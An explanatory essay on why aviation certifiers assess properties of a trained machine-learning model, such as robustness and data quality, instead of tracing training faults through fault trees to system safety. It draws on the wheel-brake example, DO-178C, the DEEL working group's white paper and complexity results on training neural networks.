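# Why certifiers check properties of a trained model instead of tracing training faults to system safety

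## What does certification require of a component?

In certification, the maker of an aircraft or a train shows an authority that the machine is safe enough to carry people. An airliner needs approval from a state regulator, and European railway equipment needs a report from an independent safety assessor. Cars have no certificate for individual pieces of equipment, but a new model has to conform to national and international rules, and manufacturers adopt standards such as ISO 26262, on the safety of vehicle electronics, largely by choice. In all three industries, engineers break the machine into functions and components and argue what each is for, how it could go wrong, and how bad that would be.

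Machine learning produces a program's behaviour from examples instead of from written instructions. Aircraft makers want it for jobs such as finding a runway in a camera image, which nobody knows how to program adequately by hand. Engineers have trouble making the usual safety argument for a machine-learned component. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a French working group, proposed looking at properties such as robustness and data quality. The trouble is easiest to see after following an ordinary function through the usual procedure.

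### One function, from hazard to number

The example function is braking an airliner's wheels on the ground. SAE, an engineering society that writes aerospace standards, uses it for teaching. The aircraft is an invented one, the S18, which carries 300 to 350 passengers on flights averaging five hours. *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) rebuilds the example as a mathematical model and provides numbers for it.

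The safety assessment identifies what could go wrong in a system, how severe each failure would be and how rare it must be. It starts before engineers have settled the design. They list each function's failure conditions, which include losing the function and performing it when nobody wanted it. For the brakes, one condition is the loss of all wheel braking during a landing or a rejected take-off. Others are uncommanded braking of all the wheels during the take-off roll, and uncommanded braking of a single wheel that nobody notices.

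Next they grade each condition by its effects. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses five classes. All but the mildest carry a quantitative safety objective, the highest average probability per flight hour that the regulator will accept. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for aircraft makers, sets them out roughly like this:

| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
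|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (the maker need not prove it) |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵, "remote" |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷, "extremely remote" |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹, "extremely improbable" |

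The rule behind the circular is also from August 2024. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the agency's criteria for these assessments and adopted the "hazardous" class that European authorities already used.

On the S18, loss of all braking must be extremely remote. Uncommanded braking with all wheels locked must also be extremely remote before V1, the speed up to which the crew can still abandon the take-off. After V1, uncommanded braking of all wheels must be extremely improbable. The requirement for much the same malfunction becomes a hundred times stricter within seconds, because it depends on what the aircraft is doing at the time.

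The 10⁻⁹ figure dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so the authority assumed no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values, reasoning that aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

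One event per billion flight hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft, so engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of parts instead of demonstrating it in flight. The FAA treats the result as one piece of evidence among others. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

### Tracing causes

Talk about causes needs a vocabulary, and the usual one comes from the French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie. In the version that Joshi, Heimdahl and colleagues (2006), in *Model-Based Safety Analysis*, give, a fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the service going wrong as a result. Suppose a programmer types the wrong wheel speed into the anti-skid program. That is a fault, and it lies dormant until the wheels reach that speed. The computer then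 holds a wrong value for the brake command, which is an error. If the brakes release during a landing, that is a failure. Many errors never get so far. And the failure of one component is a fault for the next: when the brake computer sends a wrong command, the hydraulics receive it as a fault from outside. (The FAA uses "error" for the human mistake itself, which Laprie would call a fault.)

Engineers trace this chain in both directions. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they work upward from the parts, asking how each one can fail and what that would do to the system. For example, a meter valve, which lets hydraulic pressure through to a wheel, can fail closed, which stops that wheel from braking in the normal mode. Bozzano and colleagues gave this event a probability of 3.25 × 10⁻⁶.

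To build a fault tree, engineers start with a system failure, such as the loss of all wheel braking, and work down to the combinations of part failures that would cause it. One such combination is the failure of both hydraulic pumps and the pressure accumulator that backs them up. Engineers call a combination a minimal cut set if removing any one of its failures would leave too few to cause the system failure.

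Designers also use the tree to choose the architecture. The first S18 design had one hydraulic circuit and one control computer, and a preliminary assessment led the designers to add a second of each. Joshi and colleagues describe the same reasoning in SAE's earlier version of the example, where a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight on the probability of losing all braking led the designers to give each wheel two independent sets of pistons. Spread over a five-hour flight, that limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the objective for a hazardous condition.

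For the final design, Bozzano and colleagues found no single failure that would remove all braking, but six pairs and 627 triples that would. Their combined probability was at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰; the full computation ran out of time, so only a lower bound is available. Uncommanded braking of one wheel had a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, against an objective of 10⁻⁹, and any one of nine faults was enough to cause it. The model leaves out flight phase and speed, so these results don't establish how safe a real brake would be, but a designer can still use the list of nine faults to address each one. Using the model, Bozzano and colleagues also found a misplaced accumulator in the second design whose failure could apply the brakes without a command. SAE's document mentions this problem only in the third design.

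This works because the list of causes is finite and someone knows what each part does when it breaks. The brake model has 33 failure modes and 261 variables that switch individual faults on and off, and a computer can do most of the bookkeeping.

### Software gets rigour instead of a failure rate

Software fits badly into this arithmetic. It does not wear out, and a mistake in a program is present on the first flight and in every copy, so a second computer running the same program can fail at the same time as the first. Engineers also cannot be certain from testing that a program is free of mistakes, because a complex system has too many states to test.

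The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a set of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Similarly, it considers an exhaustive part-by-part failure analysis of modern microcircuits impractical, so it lets engineers analyse functions instead and compensate for the uncertainty with pessimistic assumptions, such as assuming that every failure mode leads to the condition they are trying to prevent. So certifiers had given up complete tracing of causes in some cases well before neural networks came along.

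The rigour a component needs depends on the harm it could do. Each function gets a development assurance level, from E (no safety effect) to A (catastrophic). Delseny and colleagues note that the choice of level also accounts for what the surrounding architecture would mitigate. The standards assign software only a level, not a failure probability, and the FAA reserves numerical probabilities for what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard.

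The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which American and European regulators both recognise. Developers start from what the system must do and refine it until each requirement is precise enough to program and test. For example, the meter valve in the brake model, although it is hardware, has the precise requirement that pressure leaves the valve if and only if pressure arrives and there is an electrical or mechanical brake command. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA researcher Goodloe gives the general form for software. If a condition ψ is true when the program starts, the program must finish in a state where a condition φ is true. Goodloe calls this kind of requirement an actionable specification. Once developers can write down φ, they can also work out what counts as misbehaviour.

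Developers then record links from each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. The links run both ways, so a reviewer can justify each line of code by a requirement (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*). Suppose a line of the brake computer's code shuts off normal hydraulic pressure. The reviewer follows the link to the requirement that pressure be cut when the computer is no longer valid, and then to the test that triggers this condition. If a line has no link to a requirement, the reviewer has found behaviour that nobody asked for.

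Measuring test coverage is a second way to find such behaviour. For the most critical software, the tests must make every decision in the code produce each of its possible outcomes, and every condition within a decision take each of its possible values. For the instruction "if the pedal is down and the wheel is turning, send pressure", three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. If tests derived from the requirements never reach some branch, either a requirement is missing or the branch should not be there.

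### What training does

So far, certifiers have mostly limited themselves to offline supervised training, in which engineers finish training the model before they install it. For a runway detector, engineers would collect images and label each with the right answer. They would then choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A neural network is one such function. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies another simple operation and passes on the output.

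Write the function as h with weights θ, the images as x₁ to xₙ and the labels as u₁ to uₙ. A loss ℓ measures how far an answer is from its label, and training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ)

Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights θ a little in the opposite direction, to θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the length of the step.

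A model with a single weight w, whose output for an input x is w times x, can show how gradient descent works. Suppose the only training example is x = 2 with the label 6, and w starts at 2. The output is 4 and the squared error is 4. The gradient is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 the weight moves to 2.8. The output is now 5.6 and the squared error is 0.16. After a few more steps, w settles at 3.

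Engineers choose settings such as η by comparing trained versions on a second set of examples, and they measure final performance on a separate third set. They then freeze the weights, so the model does not keep learning in flight. The frozen model and the processing around it form the machine-learnt component.

### What breaks

A frozen model is still software, and programmers can follow DO-178C when they write the code that runs it. But that code does little more than multiply and add. The component's response to an image depends on the weights, and no weight corresponds to a requirement. In the toy model, w = 3 at least means "triple the input". In a network the weights act together, and Vidot and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot trace the resulting expression to any higher-level functional requirement. Engineers therefore cannot use traceability to show that the implementation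 is complete, or that it contains nothing extra.

Test coverage also stops being useful for neural networks. In conventional software, measuring it can expose unwanted branches, but a neural network has hardly any branches. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

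Often the precise requirement is missing as well. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird for a program that sorts pictures of birds. Similarly, no text lists every way a runway can look through every camera in every light. Engineers can instead describe the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions and inputs for which the component is designed and approved. For example, it might cover certain kinds of runway, by day, above a minimum visibility. They then have to show that their images, which take the place of the written requirement, represent that domain well enough.

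This last problem depends on the task. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, has built a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (who works at Collins) report that the company and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance for it, at level D and with no reduction in rigour. The network's weights are as untraceable as those of one that recognises runways, but because a conventional method exists for its task, engineers have something exact to compare it with. They have no such reference for runways, and perception is where they most want machine learning.

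A mistake can also enter in a new place, the training data. Give the toy model a second example, x = 1, whose correct label is 3. Training still ends at w = 3. If somebody mistypes that label as 5, the weight that minimises the total squared error becomes 3.4, and every answer is 13% too high, including the answer to the correctly labelled example. The training program has not changed, so a reviewer who read it line by line would find nothing wrong.

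In Laprie's terms, the wrong label is a training-phase fault, meaning a human action or choice in preparing data or training a model that could harm the safety of the system. To include it in a fault tree, an engineer would have to know how it changed the weights, which inputs now get a wrong answer, and what the aircraft would be doing when one of those inputs arrived. Calculating the change in the weights takes a line of algebra when there is only one weight, but a network that finds runways may have millions.

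## Why did certification engineers turn from faults to properties?

The French working group set out to trace such faults anyway. It belonged to DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme on "dependable and explainable learning", and began work in Toulouse in April 2019. Airbus, Safran, Thales and the French defence procurement agency sent engineers, as did the state railway SNCF, the carmaker Renault and the parts maker Continental. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers joined them. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, counts 48 sessions in which members taught one another about certification and machine learning.

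The group limited itself to offline supervised learning, which Delseny and colleagues call a reasonable first step towards certification. It left out cybersecurity and most questions about the code and chips that run a finished model, but it included the most critical systems. Existing standards had no objectives for collecting data or training a model, so the group asked which properties a system with machine learning should have before anyone certifies it.

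### The plan

One way to answer was to walk through the development of a typical model. Developers specify the function, collect data, and choose an activation function (the simple operation that each unit applies to its sum), the initial weights and an optimisation method. At each step the engineers would ask where somebody could introduce a fault and how it would affect the system's behaviour, then look for ways to prevent it, detect it or limit the damage. This is similar to the failure modes and effects analysis of the wheel brake, but it examines design choices instead of valves.

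Delseny and colleagues needed a broad definition of a fault. In ordinary software, a wrong output usually means that somebody made a mistake. A learned model gives some wrong outputs even when everyone has worked well, because it generalises from a sample. The group therefore defined a fault by its possible effect on safety, not by a wrong output. This makes the plan harder to carry out, since an engineer has to know something about a choice's effect on safety before calling it a fault.

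The engineers gave up at this point because, they wrote, the "opacity and complexity" of training made finding a fault's effect on system safety "intractable in practice". They turned instead to what they called high-level properties, such as robustness or data quality. These lie between design choices and system safety, and engineers can assess each one separately. The engineers knew fault analysis well, so their experience gives the claim some weight, but the white paper supports it with only a single sentence and includes no failed calculation or estimate of the effort involved.

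### A fault that is easy to trace

To illustrate the plan, Delseny and colleagues chose a fault they admit is trivial, which is to start training with every weight at zero. A very small network is enough to show what happens:

y = v · tanh(wx + a) + c

The function tanh is S-shaped, passes through zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The weights are w and v. The biases, a and c, are numbers that the network adds whatever the input is. Take the two correct examples from the earlier toy model, x = 1 with label 3 and x = 2 with label 6, and set all four numbers to zero. The network outputs 0 both times, so its errors y − u are −3 and −6. For the squared error, the gradient has four parts, each averaged over the two examples:

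- For v it is 2(y − u) · tanh(wx + a), which is zero because tanh(0) = 0.
- For w it is 2(y − u) · v · (1 − tanh²(wx + a)) · x, which is zero because v = 0.
- For a it is the same expression without the final x, so it is also zero.
- For c it is 2(y − u), which averages −9.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves c from 0 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. Since v, w and a are still zero, the next step also changes only c, this time to 1.62. Training continues this way until c settles at 4.5, the average of the two labels, so the trained network outputs 4.5 for every input.

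Adding more tanh units or layers doesn't help. Every hidden unit outputs zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. Those weights are also zero, so no gradient reaches any earlier parameters, and only the output bias learns.

A runway detector with this fault would report the same runway position for every image. Before training, an engineer can work out that zero weights would produce a constant output, which would give misleading guidance on almost every approach. The developers would also notice the fault quickly, because the loss would stop falling while it was still large.

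### Two faults that are hard to trace

Suppose instead that somebody picks a slightly unsuitable learning rate. In the one-weight model of the previous section, a rate of 0.12 leads to w = 3 just as 0.1 does, so the choice is harmless. In a network with millions of weights, the new rate can lead to different weights with about the same average loss. The two versions might score equally well on the test images but miss different runways. An engineer could train both and compare them to decide whether 0.12 was a fault, but the answer would apply only to those two values, with every other setting fixed.

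Suppose the developers photographed most of their runways on dry days. The detector will probably do worse on wet ones, but engineers need more than this guess to build a fault tree. They need to know how often the detector gets a wet runway's position wrong, by how many metres, and whether the error lasts for one image or the whole approach. If it lasts, the pilot or another instrument may have to catch it.

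The all-zero example therefore makes the plan look easier than it was. Engineers can trace that fault because it stops nearly all learning. Certifiers should worry about the faults that let training run normally and produce a model that looks fine.

### What the group proposed instead

Delseny and colleagues settled on eight high-level properties, drawing on the literature, existing standards and discussion among the members.

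| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Auditability | How far an independent examiner can check the development and verification of the system |
| Data quality | How far the data are free of defects and have the desired features |
| Explainability | How far people can understand the model's behaviour |
| Maintainability | Whether engineers can extend or improve the system while it still meets its unchanged requirements |
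| Resilience | Whether the system keeps operating after a fault or an error |
| Robustness | Globally, whether the system does its job despite abnormal or unknown inputs; locally, how far it gives equivalent answers to similar inputs |
| Specifiability | How far a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely |
| Verifiability | Whether someone can evaluate the implementation and determine that it meets its requirements |

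The properties on this list are of different kinds. Developers can check data quality before training, but robustness is a property of the finished model. Resilience depends heavily on the surrounding system, as with the second hydraulic circuit on the S18. Specifiability depends largely on the task, which is why the cruising-altitude network is easier to specify than a runway detector.

The group also worked backwards, starting from techniques that already have good properties and asking what they could be used for. One is the decision tree, a program that reaches its answer through a series of simple decisions about the input. An engineer can explain an answer by reading off these decisions, which can also serve as detailed requirements for the programmers. Another is a small collision-avoidance network, about which a computer can prove certain statements. But techniques with such properties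 are often less capable. In the group's comparison, linear models are easy to interpret but perform poorly on complex problems, while neural networks work well on inputs as large as images.

From this, Delseny and colleagues identified seven research challenges. Six are properties from the table: resilience, specifiability, data quality (to which they added representativeness), explainability, robustness and verifiability. The other is probabilistic assessment, which means connecting a model's error rate on a dataset with a safety objective such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They listed dozens of open questions under these headings, including how to prove that a dataset represents the operational design domain, whether several dissimilar models can serve as backups for one another, how to identify behaviour that training has added and nobody asked for, and when to stop testing.

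### The argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with what a fault tree needs, which is the effect of each fault on the system. A fault in training changes the weights, the weights change the component's answers, and the answers change what the aircraft does. In offline learning there is no other route, because the frozen weights are all that training leaves behind. (A bad choice of test images is a different kind of fault. It leaves the weights alone and spoils the evidence about them.)

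The argument depends mainly on the premise that nobody can, in practice, work out how a given training fault changes a model's weights and answers. The group based this premise on its experience. There are exceptions, including the all-zero network and the one-weight model, but "in practice" allows for a few. If the premise holds for most training faults, engineers cannot trace those faults all the way to system safety.

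The group then needed something else to check, so it assumed that certain properties matter for safety and that engineers can assess them without reconstructing the training. It based the first assumption on expert judgement. Some properties are much easier to assess than others. Local robustness has an exact definition, but people still disagree about what an explanation is for. Goodloe remarks that robustness attracts so much research partly because it is one of the few properties that anyone can specify precisely. Engineers could end up checking the properties they can define, whether or not those properties keep the aircraft safe.

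The group's first plan for using properties also had a gap. After giving up on tracing faults to system safety, the group planned to study how each design choice affects a property such as robustness. But that effect also depends on training. An engineer who can't predict which runways a learning rate of 0.12 will make the model get wrong generally can't predict how it will affect robustness either. Switching to properties only spares the engineer from predicting how the component's answers will affect the aircraft.

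Properties are useful because engineers can measure them on the finished model. For example, they can slightly change the brightness of a runway image and check whether the reported position stays the same. The result is equally valid whether the learning rate was good, bad or mistyped, so nobody has to trace the training. Later in the white paper, Delseny and colleagues argue that standards should focus on the properties the model must have after training, rather than impose a particular model or training technique. Developers might be allowed to relax some of the earlier steps if they could fully prove the top-level requirements at the end, but they would need to take more care with those steps if the final checks were weak.

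### Did anyone trace such faults in written software?

Even for hand-written software, certifiers never calculated the safety effect of a skipped review or a sloppy test. Rushby (2011) calls this a conundrum in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. DO-178B, the predecessor of today's standard for airborne software, had 66 objectives. Developers had to meet all of them at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. The objectives concern correctness, but the levels are based on hazards with maximum allowed rates of occurrence, and nobody has a formula for how much meeting another objective lowers the failure rate.

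Still, the method seems to work. When Rushby wrote, before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. He credits sound standards, diligent oversight and the industry's habits. Investigators study every accident and incident, and aircraft change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, so the standards can keep up. Certifiers could accept a process without calculating the effect of each lapse because they had seen what it produced.

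They also had traceability and test coverage, so a reviewer could find many of the consequences of a lapse in the finished program. Rushby adds that developers must write very detailed requirements to achieve coverage, because tests written from vague ones would not reach every branch of the code. A machine-learned runway detector lacks both the long record and the traceable code.

Rushby's preferred answer to the conundrum doesn't carry over well to machine learning. In his answer, developers try to show that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. They can't be certain that it is, but more evidence of correctness makes perfection more probable, which lowers the expected failure rate. A runway detector, however, will give some wrong answers even if its developers do everything right, so a careful process can't make it likely to be perfect.

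The sceptic is partly right. The difficulty of tracing faults would not by itself rule out certifying a training process if decades of evidence showed that the process produced safe models, but there isn't such evidence yet. When the DEEL group later tried to build a certification strategy for a program that reads French railway signals, it found many sources of uncertainty, including differences between datasets and the choice of loss function. Pagetti reports that the group concluded a process-based approach was insufficient and wanted to add statistical guarantees on the model's performance.

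### What about processors?

Modern processors are also too complicated for an aircraft maker to understand fully, yet authorities approve aircraft that contain them. The group pursued this comparison in what it called a similarity analysis, looking for certified technology that shares some of the difficult features of machine learning.

Delseny and colleagues found that confidence in a bought-in processor comes largely from experience. Authorities look at how long the chip has been in service, how widely people use it and whether the rate of newly discovered defects is falling. Much of this experience comes from phones and household appliances. The chip also has a precisely defined set of instructions, and every test of the aircraft's software on the chip also tests the chip a little. A runway detector, by contrast, does one job in comparatively few machines, and its possible inputs are far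 harder to define. Processors get through certification because other evidence makes up for their opacity, and a new machine-learnt component lacks most of that evidence.

The Kalman filter, which estimates quantities such as an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, is a closer match. Like a learned model, it makes statistical estimates, and its behaviour depends on data as well as code, so checking the code is not enough. The aviation standard DO-229 therefore gives very detailed recommendations on the kinds and numbers of tests for filters in positioning systems, which is possible because engineers have precise statistical knowledge of satellite errors, gravity and the upper atmosphere. A Kalman filter also takes only a few inputs and contains a model of the physics. Delseny and colleagues observe that following this example would mean writing a separate standard for every function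 that uses machine learning.

Certification engineers had a similar experience with statistical estimates of a program's longest running time on a complex chip. They use these estimates in certified systems, but support them with analysis of the hardware and software. Nobody can yet analyse a large neural network in the same way.

### Certifying the process or the product

These comparisons reflect two approaches to certification. In process-based certification, the maker shows that it followed a set development process, and the authority takes this as assurance that the product meets the rules. Most current standards work this way. In property-based certification, the maker shows that the product has a set of agreed properties. Delseny and colleagues expected authorities to combine the two. They said the main difficulty with relying on properties is proving that the chosen set covers everything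 certification is meant to achieve.

The FAA had already sponsored work on such a set. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA paper, traces it to a workshop in December 2015. There are three Overarching Properties:

- *Intent*: the written description of what the product should do is a correct and complete record of what people need from it, including safety needs.
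- *Correctness*: the product does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Holloway explains the reasoning with an imaginary oracle called Quinn, who is always right. If the three properties are sufficient and Quinn says that a product has them, an authority can approve it without knowing who built it or how, including training details such as learning rates.

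Without him, an authority has to know that the properties are sufficient and that the product has them. Holloway acknowledges that sufficiency is an assumption. Since 2016 the people who developed the properties had challenged doubters to describe a product that had all three and still should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. He adds that nobody has shown today's methods to be sufficient either, though they have an impressive record. Existing methods can establish with certainty that a product has the properties only in very simple cases. Authorities would therefore still need to examine the development process, including a model's training, and the maker would have to define that process and follow it.

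Daw and Holloway argue in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that robustness and explainability are not Overarching Properties for machine learning, because they are not enough to show that a system behaves as intended. They would put the required degree of robustness in the written description, under Intent. Correctness would cover the tests of whether the model achieves it, along with an argument that those tests are good enough. Innocuity would cover what happens when an input falls outside the tested range. In one case study they cite, engineers examined a neural network that monitors the battery of an aircraft recorder's backup power supply. The engineers could establish Innocuity, but the data were not representative enough to establish Intent and Correctness fully.

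Innocuity is the difficult property to show for a runway system. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, examined a hypothetical aid that uses three cameras and neural networks to line up an aircraft with the centre of the runway after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the study but does not treat it as policy. Engineers cannot always trace parts of a neural network to requirements, so a reviewer cannot simply look for the parts that trace to no requirement.

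Paul and colleagues avoid this problem by asking engineers to list every way the network component could contribute to an unacceptable effect and write a requirement for each. The requirement can apply to the component or to the equipment that receives its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if the three steering corrections disagree for ten cycles in a row. This limits the harm from a wrong answer even if nobody knows which training choice caused it. The method depends on the list being complete, which they concede is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world.

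Daw and Holloway don't offer authorities a checklist for judging such a case. They think a checklist suits mature technology, where everyone already agrees on the objectives, and that the maker of something new has to argue for both the objectives and its way of meeting them.

### Necessary, but not sufficient

Delseny and colleagues made a more modest claim for their eight properties than the one behind the Overarching Properties. They considered the eight, taken together, necessary but not sufficient for using machine learning in their industries. They did not strictly require every property, since they would let a model remain a black box, with no demonstration of robustness or explainability, if the safety assessment required neither. By March 2022, Pagetti was presenting eleven properties, with repeatability, provability and monitorability added.

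The all-zero network shows why a few good properties aren't enough to establish that a model is safe. It outputs 4.5 for every input, so it has perfect local robustness, which can be proved in one line. Its training data contain no mistakes and its behaviour is easy to explain, but it gets both of its training examples wrong.

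## Why can the effect of a training choice not be calculated in advance?

The French group's only evidence that engineers can't work out how a training fault changes a model was its own experience. Mathematics and experiments explain much of that experience, but also suggest that many training choices do less damage than one might fear.

### Training as a repeated update

In gradient descent, the computer applies the same rule again and again:

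θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇Lₜ(θₜ)

Here t is the step number, and Lₜ is the loss on the examples used in step t. Training often takes many thousands of steps, and each starts from the result of the previous one.

For the one-weight model, an engineer can calculate everything. With the single example x = 2 and its label 6, the rule becomes

wₜ₊₁ − 3 = (1 − 8η)(wₜ − 3)

At η = 0.1, the distance from the correct weight shrinks to a fifth of its previous value at every step. If somebody nudges w by 0.5 with ten steps to go, the final weight changes by 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.00000005. The engineer can work this out before training, without knowing what w will be at that step.

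Training choices interact even in this model. Suppose the developers change their units, so that the example becomes x = 4 with the label 12. The correct weight is still 3, but the factor is now 1 − 32η. At a learning rate of 0.02 the factor is 0.36, and training works. At 0.1 it is −2.2, so the weight overshoots further at every step. An engineer who examined each choice separately would miss the fault, because a rate of 0.1 worked in the old units and the new units work at a rate of 0.02.

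With two weights in a row, the simple formula disappears. If the output is v times w times x, the answer is right whenever vw = 3, and the original example gives these updates:

- w becomes w − 8ηv(vw − 3)
- v becomes v − 8ηw(vw − 3)

Each weight's change now depends on the other weight, so training no longer multiplies a small change in a starting weight by a fixed factor. With η = 0.02 and starting weights v = 0.1 and w = −0.09, both weights reach 1.73 within about twenty steps. If w starts at −0.11 instead, both reach −1.73. The difference of 0.02 in w has grown to 3.46. It happens to be harmless here because the product of the weights is 3 either way, so the two networks give the same answer to every input.

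For a large network, engineers can still write down the effect of a tiny change. They multiply it by one matrix for each remaining step, I − ηHₜ, where Hₜ contains the second derivatives of the loss. But each matrix depends on the weights at that step, so they have to run the training to find it. If the change isn't tiny, the altered run passes through different weights and the matrices no longer apply. (Engineers do use approximations of this kind to estimate the influence of individual training examples.)

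In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how such changes grow in real networks. They trained small image classifiers, copied a network partway through, slightly altered the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. At the very start of training, changing a single weight sent the copies to different solutions, as shown by the fact that blends of the two finished networks' weights had a higher loss than either network. Reordering the units of one network to match the other didn't help, which suggests that the two had learned different functions, unlike the pair in the toy example.

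However, the sensitivity faded quickly. The same small change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large changes mattered. The gap between the weights did not grow exponentially, although a simple theory of chaos predicts that it would. Wider, shallower networks and a slower start made training more stable but didn't remove the sensitivity at the beginning.

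### Three meanings of "intractable"

Delseny and colleagues didn't specify which kind of difficulty they meant by "intractable". There are at least three possibilities:

- **Hard in complexity theory.** No known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.
- **Too costly.** A method exists, but nobody can afford the computing.
- **Impossible to learn from feasible data.** The data that engineers can collect don't contain the answer, however much computing they have.

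A problem can be intractable in one of these senses but not the others. For example, retraining a huge model once is easy by the standards of complexity theory but may still be too expensive.

### What the hardness results prove

Most complexity results about training concern finding the best weights. The problem is to decide whether any weights keep a given network's total error on given data below a set limit. According to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), Blum and Rivest proved that this is NP-complete for a network with a single hidden layer of two units. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most researchers believe none exists. The 2026 paper adds a similar result about a design choice, showing that finding the smallest network that fits the data is NP-hard,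 which means at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem.

Training may be harder still. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that it is as hard as deciding whether any system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That decision problem defines the class ∃ℝ, which complexity theorists think is larger than NP. The proof relied on unusual connections between the units, but *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proved the same for ordinary, fully connected networks with only two inputs and two outputs. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

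Finding the best weights is easier for some networks. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gives an efficient method for ReLU networks of any fixed size in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit.

Developers run gradient descent for a limited number of steps and use the resulting weights, which certifiers don't need to be the best possible. An engineer can find the effect of a particular fault by introducing it deliberately, training again and comparing the two models. This takes about twice as long as training once, which is easy by the standards of complexity theory.

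In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2018), Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang studied how to predict the weights that gradient descent will actually reach, which is closer to the certifiers' problem. They designed training examples that make the weights behave like a digital circuit. A weight of +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means the circuit hasn't computed the value yet. A short series of examples acts as a logic gate, reading two weights and writing the result into a third. The computer goes through the whole set repeatedly in the same order, and each pass runs the circuit again.

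Because such gates can carry out any computation, determining whether the first weight will ever become positive is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Problems this hard are called PSPACE-hard, and they include a generalised version of chess. The result applies to support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, and to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A general shortcut for predicting training in detail is therefore very unlikely to exist.

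This result still doesn't show that anyone's runway detector is unpredictable. Chatziafratis and colleagues chose both the examples and their order to build the circuit, and photographs of runways are unlikely to produce one by accident. In the support vector machine, the weights also stay close to a single solution after a while, so the complicated behaviour consists of small movements around it. Finally, "ever" can cover an astronomical number of passes through the data. If the number is fixed and practical, the engineer can find the outcome by running the training.

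Checking a trained network is also hard in theory. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a property holds for every input is coNP-complete, even for ReLU networks four units wide. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly, but no known method always confirms quickly that none exists. The proof applies to networks whose weights are given, so it has no bearing on how training produced them. If this difficulty were the obstacle, switching to properties would not have helped the French group, because robustness is a property that must hold for every input.

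*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies networks whose weights may lie anywhere within small ranges, as they might after an unknown error in training. Checking these networks is ∃ℝ-complete, even when they are so simple that they would be easy to check with fixed weights. Like the other results, this one is about the worst case, so none of them proves the white paper's claim about practice.

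### The cost of trying everything

Engineers could try to avoid prediction by training a model for every combination of choices, but this would take a lot of computation. Suppose the developers of a runway detector face 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to discard blurred images or add mirrored copies of some images. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Training also involves chance, so they might train each combination with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data. That makes about 10.5 million training runs. If each run took an hour on one processor, a thousand processors would need more than 14 months.

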